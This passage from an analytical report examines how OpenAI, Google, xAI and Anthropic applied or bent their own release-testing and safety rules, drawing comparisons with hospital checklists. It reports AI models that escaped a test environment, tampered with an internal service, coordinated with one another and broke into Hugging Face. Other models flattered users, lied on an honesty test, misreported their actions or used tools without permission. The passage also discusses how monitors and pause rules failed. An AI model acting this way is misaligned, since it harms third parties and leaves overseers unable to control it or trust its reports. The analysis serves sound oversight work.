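Participants asked for worked examples, freedom to adapt the list to their product, and checks at points where their teams already paused. They also wanted visible support from senior leaders, and some wanted companies to include fairness in the measures they use to judge teams. That last request is in tension with the fear of gaming, because rating teams on fairness would encourage them to make their records look good as well as to find time for fairness.

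The researchers had not yet tested the checklist in use, so the study shows only what practitioners thought would work. They recruited participants through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, which probably attracted people who already cared about fairness. The study therefore offers little guidance on persuading an engineer who considers the exercise a waste of time. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues later examined how practitioners customise a fairness checklist, because general-purpose resources can lack the detail a particular team needs.

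### More recent studies of product teams

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that many practitioners take steps toward responsible AI, though often small ones. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers working with generative AI, about 80% of survey respondents reported at least one responsible practice. The most common were considering or protecting data privacy (46.9%), taking a course on responsible or ethical AI (42.6%) and asking about the limitations of the data or model (38.3%). A manager can take a course or ask a question without delaying a product. The figures are self-reported and include voluntary as well as required actions.

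The product managers had unclear responsibilities and few incentives, and they saw small actions as less risky than larger ones. Some organisations later formalised such practices by expecting teams to use particular evaluation tools or arranging structured reviews with other teams. In one example, people had a reason to use the process because compliance staff or regulators might audit the records. As with Ontario's surgical checklist, though, records alone may not show how well people did the work.

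*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners from a six-year period. It concludes that practitioners still face limited training, uneven support from their organisations and a lack of measures that fit their daily work. Madaio's participants had asked for much the same help in 2020. Most of these problems are external barriers or gaps in knowledge rather than disagreement with the rule, so more evidence about harm would not by itself remove them.

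## Release testing and safety reports at OpenAI, Google and xAI

Most researchers spent less than two hours on NeurIPS's impact statement. A release evaluation at an AI company can be far more burdensome, because it can delay a product whose launch date the company's leaders have already chosen. In several cases since 2024, outsiders have learned what a company did when a required step threatened to delay a launch.

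### One week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Sun Journal, some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the new tests to meet the launch date. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and the testers completed the evaluations in one week. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the newspaper's three anonymous sources.

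A spokesperson replied that the launch had been stressful but that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process". A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, said a week was enough to complete them, but the timing had been "squeezed". The team member added that the team had decided not to work that way again.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both sides agree that the tests took a week, and nobody said the team had skipped one. It matters more whether a bad result could still have changed the launch. The team had prepared for that possibility in April, when company leaders agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This made a bad result much easier to act on, since the company could keep its launch date. The team also rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in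 several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The weak point was internal review. The team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed the results, that it would have little time to analyse them.

Many employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and they were probably right, since OpenAI wrote a year later that none of its models could yet pose severe risks. They objected because the company was treating its new procedure as an afterthought. Their worry was reasonable even for a harmless model, because staff who get used to rushing the tests may also rush them for a dangerous one.

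Testing time alone is a poor measure of how faithfully a lab follows its safety procedures. In 2025, after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews, its head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, said that automation had helped it find "a good balance", according to The Decoder. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires automated tests for every model it covers, and adds slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or outside expert reviews, when the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. Automated tests can cover more in a week than people could in a month, but somebody still has to decide what to do when the results conflict with what people using the model report.

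### Good scores and uneasy testers

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the update came to be released.

OpenAI trains its models by rewarding the responses that score best on a mixture of signals. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

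| Check before launch | What it covered | What it showed about the update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality | Generally good results |
| Expert testers using the model | How it behaves in practice | Some disliked its tone, and some felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing about sycophancy, which they did not measure |
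| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease because users in the trial had responded well. It finished the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version. It later described the launch as "the wrong call".

In most of the hospital cases, experts doubted a safety step that somebody else wanted. Here the experts' doubts were the warning, but the formal tests outweighed them. The user trial was also misleading, because people often like flattery and a model could score better by being more sycophantic.

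The decision was harder at the time than it looks now. None of the testers had explicitly identified sycophancy. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, points out that models often seem odd during development and that it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with them. It estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before release, and that nearly all of them appeared favourable.

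Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. If they feel uneasy about an update, the chance that it is faulty is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.3} \approx 0.23$$

On these invented figures, more than three quarters of the warnings would be false alarms. But the testers' unease would raise the estimated risk from 10% to 23%, which is a good reason to spend a few days finding out why they are uneasy. OpenAI had released only five major updates of this kind since May 2024, too few to know how reliable its testers' instincts were.

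The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good. Previously, it had used deception tests mostly to track progress. The changes gave testers' opinions more weight but did not give testers the authority to stop a launch themselves.

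### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as having reached the High threshold for cybersecurity. Two months earlier, OpenAI had said it was planning as though each new model could reach that threshold, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

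For such a model, the framework requires strict security, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. A misaligned model may act harmfully without being instructed to, for example by evading the systems that monitor it.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, later alleged that OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). If so, the company may have broken SB 53, a Californian law that requires large AI developers to follow their own published frameworks.

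OpenAI replied that the safeguards were not required. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and promised to clarify it. Substitute tests and the judgment of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, led it to believe that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

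The framework gives OpenAI some support. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears beside the cybersecurity threshold, in the column that explains the risk. A separate passage on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High capability in any tracked area, which could mean that both conditions are necessary.

But the column that lists the safeguards contains no such condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary from April 2025, concluded that cybersecurity was the only category whose threshold triggered misalignment safeguards. It was written before the dispute, so the dispute could not have influenced that reading. The framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" as one of five arguments OpenAI can use to show that a model's misalignment risk is under control, with autonomy evaluations as the expected evidence.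 Under this design, staff would use the safeguards report to argue that a model has low autonomy, and low autonomy would not exempt them from producing the report.

OpenAI did not have robust autonomy evaluations. The Midas Project argued that the company could not be sure the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The company also handled uncertainty inconsistently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because its substitute tests had not shown otherwise.

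The critics' reading is therefore the better one, but it does not settle whether OpenAI broke the law. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months and reported signs that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment. But it reviewed the model's actions only after they had happened, and it acknowledged that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a safeguards report.

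### How an unclear rule removes a step

A required step can disappear this way without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose a team notices shortly before a launch that a rule can be read in two ways. One reading requires it to build new safeguards, document them and wait for a review, while the other lets it launch on time. The team already believes the model is safe, so the lenient reading seems to be the intended one. The team is then interpreting the rule using the very belief the rule was meant to test.

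French surgical staff had a similar problem when they could not tell what a "yes" beside "allergies" meant on their checklist. That form belonged to a national health authority, which had no operation waiting to start, whereas OpenAI decided what its own rule meant while it wanted to launch. Gallagher's critical essay *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's tracking, notes that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a model ships.

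A company could reduce the problem by following the stricter reading until it formally revises the rule. This would sometimes cause a pointless delay, but it would give the company a reason to fix unclear wording early. OpenAI had at least two months' warning that a model might reach the cybersecurity threshold.

A dispute over the next threshold, Critical, arose in July after OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Critics told Fortune (2026) that the models seemed to have reached that level, at which the framework requires safeguards before development can continue.

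### Exceptions at Google and xAI

Google commits in its safety framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

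According to Gallagher, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the Midas Project asked again, Google added that it had done more testing, which showed that the launch was safe. A week after the Deep Think update, the company brought out Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a model card for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start, which would mean that the public used the new model for seven days before Google published a report on it.

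That is an inference from timing and performance, and a high score on abstract puzzles does not make a model dangerous. But Google's first answer was weak even if Deep Think did run on the older model. More computing time can bring out abilities that a model did not show before, and the framework's condition is about performance, which had more than doubled. Google's second answer may well be true, in which case Google did test the update but failed to tell the public what it found.

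xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was late with the framework itself. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to maintain safety frameworks and follow them. In February 2025 xAI published a draft that consisted largely of placeholders, and it did not publish a fuller version until August, six months after its own deadline.

The new framework barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

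The neurosurgeon who objected to marking the skin had identified a feature of the operation that defeated the purpose of the mark. xAI's objection does not meet that standard. Dishonesty matters at least as much in a coding model as in conversation, because a coding model often works with little supervision and its users need to know whether it really ran the checks it reports.

A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just within the limit. If the test had 1,000 independent questions, a model with a true lying rate of 50% would score 49% or lower about a quarter of the time by chance. A rule with a strict limit like this therefore needs a margin for error, especially when a company can keep adjusting a model until it passes.

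Gallagher's evidence on Google and xAI comes from a watchdog that campaigns on these issues, and a group that looks for broken promises will report more broken promises than kept ones. But the companies' replies confirm the main point, that each had decided its own rule required nothing further.

### Who should run the checks

According to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, at the end of July 2026. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's denial, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The dispute is partly about whether "disbanded" is the right word, since nobody denies that OpenAI gave responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff within existing teams. After about five months in the job, the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro,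 moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

There is a good argument for putting safety specialists in engineering teams, where they can see how engineers are building a model and raise a problem while it is still easy to fix. A separate department may produce assessments that the engineers never read. TNW notes that many security organisations have made the same change and considered it an improvement.

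The argument against this change is that specialists who work beside the people launching a product may start to feel the same deadline pressure. Splitting the work by subject also means that no single team sees all the risks, and makes it harder to establish afterwards who should have objected. OpenAI had already dissolved two other safety teams, and it made this change while preparing to go public, when it had reason to cut costs.

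Michigan's catheter programme combined checks from inside and outside the unit. Nurses from the same unit watched the doctors, and staff from outside it counted the infections. OpenAI says its specialists all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain, which should give them some protection from pressure by product managers. It has not said whether anyone outside the teams repeats their measurements.

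The reorganisation did not change who made the final decision. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive or a delegate can decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, though the company's board can reverse the decision. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's advice, and can report suspected violations. These rights might help a worried engineer, but only if the engineer is willing to challenge the company's leaders.

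### A model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, about two months after the reorganisation, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The timing was awkward because, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) points out, the company's annual developer conference was the next day.

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools even if that might be unsafe. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI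 Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

This is the clearest case here of a release test working as intended. In April 2025 OpenAI had used its deception tests mainly to track progress. After the sycophancy failure, it promised to let such problems block a launch, and seventeen months later deception did block one. The promise may have helped, but so may the Hugging Face incident and a summer of bad publicity, and the available accounts do not show how much each contributed.

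The case also shows that OpenAI could still stop a launch after moving specialists into existing teams. It is a limited test of the new structure, though, because the problem was the model's behaviour, not a catastrophic capability such as helping to make a biological weapon. Stopping the launch also partly served commercial interests, since businesses don't want an agent that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions. A cautious product manager might have held this model back too. Stopping a launch over a catastrophic risk is harder, because a model that could help a terrorist may be excellent for every paying customer.

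OpenAI also had other models on the way, much as it had an older version of GPT-4o to fall back on in 2024. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). A company can give up a model more easily if it expects a better one within weeks than if it has nothing else to sell.

### Duties to publish and duties to test

Until 2026, American AI companies were accountable mostly to themselves for breaking their safety frameworks. Three states have since passed laws that change this. The table draws on Nolan and Gallagher for California's law, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) for New York's, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) for the audits in Illinois.

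| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; make no misleading statements about compliance; protect whistleblowers; report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
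| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Fines under the California and New York laws can reach $1 million for a first violation. Gallagher compares this with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. For a person worth $500,000, a proportionate fine would be about 70 cents, so an investigation and bad publicity are probably better deterrents than the fine.

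Publishing safety rules and test results lets outsiders examine a company's release decisions. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was possible only because OpenAI had published its rule and an admission that its monitoring fell short. The model's system card also disclosed that testers had spent 1,375 hours trying to get around one of its cybersecurity safeguards and had found six methods that worked on every example. The British government's AI Security Institute found another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that other layers of protection made the model safe to launch anyway.

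But a duty to publish does little to ensure that the tests are any good. A company could squeeze its evaluations into a week, as OpenAI did in 2024, and describe them accurately. If it had no test for a particular fault, as with sycophancy, it would have no bad result to disclose. (SB 53 would probably not have covered sycophancy in any case, because it concerns catastrophes that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.)

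Requiring a company to follow its own framework can improve testing, but only as far as the framework is specific. OpenAI's framework commits it to testing with the best available tools and with a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests. SB 53 can make such a commitment legally binding. A company that had promised only "appropriate testing" would have to do much less, so the law gives companies a reason to promise less.

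Companies can also separate what they promise the public from what they promise regulators. OpenAI (2026) describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the document for specific legal obligations, while the Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law. The two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, and OpenAI says that together they describe its practices. It is therefore less clear than it was in February whether breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework would still violate SB 53.

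Outside rankings have the same weakness as the laws, since they depend largely on what companies disclose. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C and xAI a failing grade, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. xAI had not answered the institute's survey. The grades are useful evidence of openness and stated policy, but not of how carefully anyone ran a test.

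Gallagher wants an independent body to write substantive minimum standards, as in financial accounting, where companies do not write the rules they are audited against. For the opposing view, she quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who considers SB 53's lack of detailed instructions arguably a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best tests. The Detroit sepsis protocol supports his caution, since guidelines recommended it long before large trials found no benefit.

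Illinois's law will go further than the other two because it requires audits, and an auditor could find a skipped evaluation or question a convenient reading of a rule. But an auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own framework would pass a company that followed a weak one. New York's sepsis rules, which combined a few fixed steps with locally written protocols and state audits, offer a possible compromise. An AI law could similarly require a few basics, such as enough time for reviewers to read the results before the launch decision, and leave the choice of tests to people who can revise them quickly.

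## Warnings before OpenAI's 2026 testing incident, and the rules that followed

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got out of their test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so no pre-release review would have covered it. The outcome depended on how staff set up the tests and responded to warnings during them.

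The table is based on two accounts that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw a model taking part in unauthorised messaging, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July response |
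| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 5 and 6 July | An internal service had failed, and responders found that models had tampered with it | They took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found |
| 7 July | The repairs were in place | Staff resumed cybersecurity evaluations |
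| 17 July | Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in the day before | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 and 20 July | A new alert led responders to the models' activity | They stopped the evaluations, found the link to the break-in and told Hugging Face |

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, about six weeks after the first warning and two weeks after the June alert. The responders in June had worked out that models were passing messages to one another, as the team had seen in May. Yet when the service failed a week later, the leaders of the response still did not know about the messaging or understand its importance. Staff fixed the faults they knew about and resumed testing.

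### The advice not to stop

Press reports describe the June advice as a decision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff "determined" that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI says they "advised" this, so it is unclear whether they could have stopped the run themselves or were giving an opinion to someone who could.

The public record does not give the staff's reasons, so any explanation is a guess. An evaluation that asks models to hack software is likely to set off security tools, so once staff traced the alert to such a test, they may have considered it explained. They may also have trusted the barriers around the test, or not known what the other team had seen in May. Nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that the staff were resisting a safety procedure, and it isn't clear that they had a rule for when to stop a test.

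It is also easy to judge them too harshly, because everyone who reads this timeline knows how it ended. In the anaesthesia experiment that Frederick Cheney described, reviewers were more critical of the same care when they believed the patient's injury was permanent. To judge fairly, a reader would need to know how many similar alerts that spring did not lead to an incident.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the summary it published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", which is closer to admitting a mistake. The headline of TNW's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* goes further than either account, since an earlier response might not have prevented the breach.

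### Safeguards that OpenAI did not use

IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes how staff handled the warnings. OpenAI's earlier choice to run these internal tests without the safeguards in its public products also mattered. Those safeguards are filters that block dangerous requests, instructions for models to stay within bounds, and a second model that can review risky actions.

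Leaving out the filters made sense because the tests were supposed to measure how capable the models were, and a filter that blocks hacking would have hidden this. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, since a monitor that only watches and alerts people does not lower a model's score. OpenAI already had programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding models, but not on these evaluations.

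OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because investigators improved the monitoring after they knew what to look for. The company also found that the standard instructions and software around ChatGPT could make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same evaluation. But such instructions might change the result the test is meant to measure, so monitoring looks like the clearer omission.

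Staff elsewhere in the company had recently stopped a different model for similar behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this internal model, which was built to work alone for long periods. The model got around restrictions, and in one case posted results on a public website despite instructions to share them only on the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI paused staff access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

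OpenAI therefore had people who recognised this kind of behaviour as a reason to stop, and pausing was practical. One possible difference is that staff were using that model in their own work and could see what it did, whereas an automated evaluation can run without anyone watching. OpenAI published its account of that pause on 20 July, the same day its responders linked the other models to Hugging Face.

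### Claims about pressure to ship

Jan Leike, who ran one of OpenAI's safety teams until 2024, told the Financial Times that the company was neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products", according to TNW. The newspaper also reported that staff were frustrated by repeated reorganisations, the latest of which spread the Preparedness team's work across other teams. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told staff to cut back on what he called side quests and concentrate on ChatGPT.

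In its August account of the incident, OpenAI said it had moved staff to security and safety work, at "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Accepting those delays suggests that OpenAI cared about more than shipping, although the decision came after a public embarrassment.

Leike's remark is weak evidence about June 2026, because he had left two years earlier and joined Anthropic, a competitor. The rushed testing of GPT-4o in 2024 is a better-documented example of a launch date reducing the time for safety work. Shipping pressure is harder to connect to the advice on 27 June, because the main model involved was not planned for release and no launch depended directly on its results. The staff running the tests may still have been in a hurry.

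### Pausing unless the alert is false

In August, OpenAI announced a new rule for the most severe alerts, such as those for a model breaching a critical security boundary. The monitoring system pages security and research staff at any hour. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The new rule reverses the burden of proof. In June the evaluation continued because nobody concluded that it had to stop. Now an evaluation that sets off a severe alert must stop unless somebody can show that nothing is wrong. This changes the outcome only when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be half an hour after an alert.

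The case for pausing under uncertainty is a matter of costs. If a pause costs $C$ and an uncontrolled incident costs $H$, and a pause would prevent the incident, pausing is worthwhile whenever the probability $p$ that the alert is real satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{H}$$

If a pause costs $100,000 and an incident costs $50 million (both figures are invented), pausing is worthwhile when more than one alert in 500 is real, a threshold of 0.002. An engineer who waits until danger seems more likely than not is using a threshold of 0.5, which is 250 times too high. With the rule, a tired engineer does not have to estimate these quantities at three in the morning.

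It should also help a junior engineer stop a senior colleague's experiment. The engineer can point to a rule, as Michigan's nurses could when they stopped a doctor, and doesn't have to prove that the experiment is dangerous.

But the rule depends heavily on what counts as a false alert. The June alert was accurate because something suspicious was happening, and responders correctly found that it came from an evaluation. If staff may call an alert false because they have traced it to a known test, they could have given the same advice under the new rule. OpenAI can close this gap by defining a false alert as one where the activity did not happen or a named person had authorised that exact activity beforehand.

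Someone also has to decide which alerts are severe. OpenAI is developing a scale for this, and its examples of behaviour that may require escalation include unauthorised coordination between models and attempts to get around boundaries. Those examples would cover what staff saw in May and June. False alarms will be a harder problem. OpenAI made the first safeguards for its long-running model conservative and has been adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. This is sensible because people learn to dismiss an alarm that is usually wrong, but each adjustment could also make the safeguards miss a real problem.

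### Who can stop a run, and who can restart it

OpenAI also promised in August to specify who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system and approve a restart. Staff paged for a severe alert can already end the experiment. This addresses the doubt about whether the on-call staff in June could do more than advise.

Naming who can approve a restart may matter just as much. The repairs of 5 and 6 July dealt with the weaknesses that responders had found, but the models soon found others. Someone who had to approve the restart might have asked why models kept attacking the same service, and whether anyone had seen this before. Asking would have helped only if that person had access to the May and June findings, so OpenAI's plan to require reports to specified teams is a necessary part of the same reform.

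### Two pauses in training

OpenAI has since halted training of its most advanced models twice. In August it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites as background the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The 2025 framework already required safeguards at that level, so the pause partly applied an existing rule. In late August some research was slowly resuming, but the largest planned training run was still on hold.

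The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered evaluations as well as training. According to OpenAI, it followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported on 29 September that the company had announced a training pause that day, more than a week after it began.

The second pause is the best evidence that OpenAI's behaviour changed. In May, testing continued after a team saw forbidden internet access, whereas in September forbidden access led to an 11-day halt. The September incident also shows that the August security work had not fully succeeded. But senior leaders presumably made the decision to halt testing on this scale, so it is little evidence of whether an on-call engineer would stop a single run alone.

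### Making the case before training

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposes that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument about risk, based on evidence, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

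The journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that after the safety case is complete, another member of staff looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent giving an independent view of the risk. The training team has to reply. The head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each of them can veto the run.

The veto is a considerable change from the Safety Advisory Group's purely advisory role. Under the guidelines, the head of safety could block a training run even if the other two reviewers wanted it. If each of three reviewers had an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would veto the run is

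$$1 - 0.5^3 = 0.875$$

A majority vote would stop it only half the time. Vetoes also block more sound runs. If each reviewer wrongly objected to one sound run in ten, vetoes would stop 27% of sound runs and a majority vote about 3%. These figures assume that reviewers judge independently, but real reviewers read the same document and work for the same company. The written dissent should help by giving them a second document, written by someone assigned to disagree.

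The guidelines also hold the leaders of a run accountable for its safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. Participants in the fairness-checklist workshops by Madaio and colleagues had asked for something similar. This accountability gives busy research leaders a personal reason to do the safety work, but also a reason to describe an incident as minor. OpenAI said in September that it was already implementing the guidelines and expected to revise them.

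### Reviews before staff use and release

By November, OpenAI required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release. The first review fills a gap because, according to OpenAI, the company's May *Frontier Governance Framework* covered internally used models only "in some cases". Employees can give a model access to valuable code and systems months before its public release.

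Neither review would have prevented the July incident, which happened while the main model was still in research. OpenAI relies more on technical barriers at that stage. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A central system can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The human decision may take 30 minutes, so it is now likely the slowest step.

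### Which rules need staff to agree with them

The new rules differ in how much they depend on people who might think them unnecessary.

| Rule | If staff do nothing | Where their judgment still counts |
|---|---|---|
| No live internet access in frontier training | The restriction remains | Designing the barrier and keeping it in place |
| Automatic stop if a model reaches the internet | The work stops | Deciding what the monitor looks for |
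| Automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time | Training pauses | Deciding what to do after acknowledging the alert |
| Pause unless staff show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | The activity may continue, unless an automatic system ends it | Calling an alert false |
| Safety case with vetoes | Training should not go ahead | Writing, challenging and accepting the argument |
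| Reviews before staff use and release | The model should stay at its current stage | Interpreting the test results |

The first three are forcing functions, like the StartBox system in surgery. They work even if every engineer finds them irritating, as long as nobody switches them off. But an automatic pause for unanswered alerts would not have triggered on 27 June, because staff answered that alert. In August, OpenAI said its eventual aim was fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, which would also remove the 30-minute judgment.

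The last three still depend on someone taking the question seriously. A responder can label an alert false without investigating it, just as a nurse can tick a box without doing the check, and a team that is sure its model is safe can write a persuasive safety case without looking hard for contrary evidence.

There is some evidence that OpenAI uses the slower checks. In September it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did poorly in alignment tests, before publishing its account of the staged reviews in November. The public evidence for the 30-minute rule is mainly OpenAI's own description. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the July incident independently, but they studied the models' behaviour, not the staff's decisions. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing its handling of the early warnings.

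The outside assessors who began work at OpenAI in November could in principle find out how staff use the rules. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that their access is narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

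OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. A company with valuable secrets can reasonably set some limits, but an engineer who felt pressure to call an alert a false alarm is unlikely to say so while the employer is listening. The logs would show only that someone responded to the alert on time.

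Assessors could learn a lot without reading anyone's messages. OpenAI could give them the number of severe alerts, the share that led to a pause, and the number that staff dismissed as false but later found to be real. Assessors could also run an unannounced drill, sending a realistic alert about a harmless experiment in the middle of the night to see whether the person on call stops the experiment.

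## Missed steps at Anthropic, a company that endorses the procedures

Several safeguards failed in 2025 and 2026 at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. These failures produced no warning, whereas staff at OpenAI saw warnings but misjudged them or failed to pass them on. There is no sign that anyone had objected to the Anthropic safeguards.

In April 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Many of its employees later signed a letter calling for the industry to coordinate on the pace of AI development. These actions don't show what each engineer thinks of each rule, but they make contempt for safety work an unlikely explanation for the failures.

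### Who tests, who signs and who can complain

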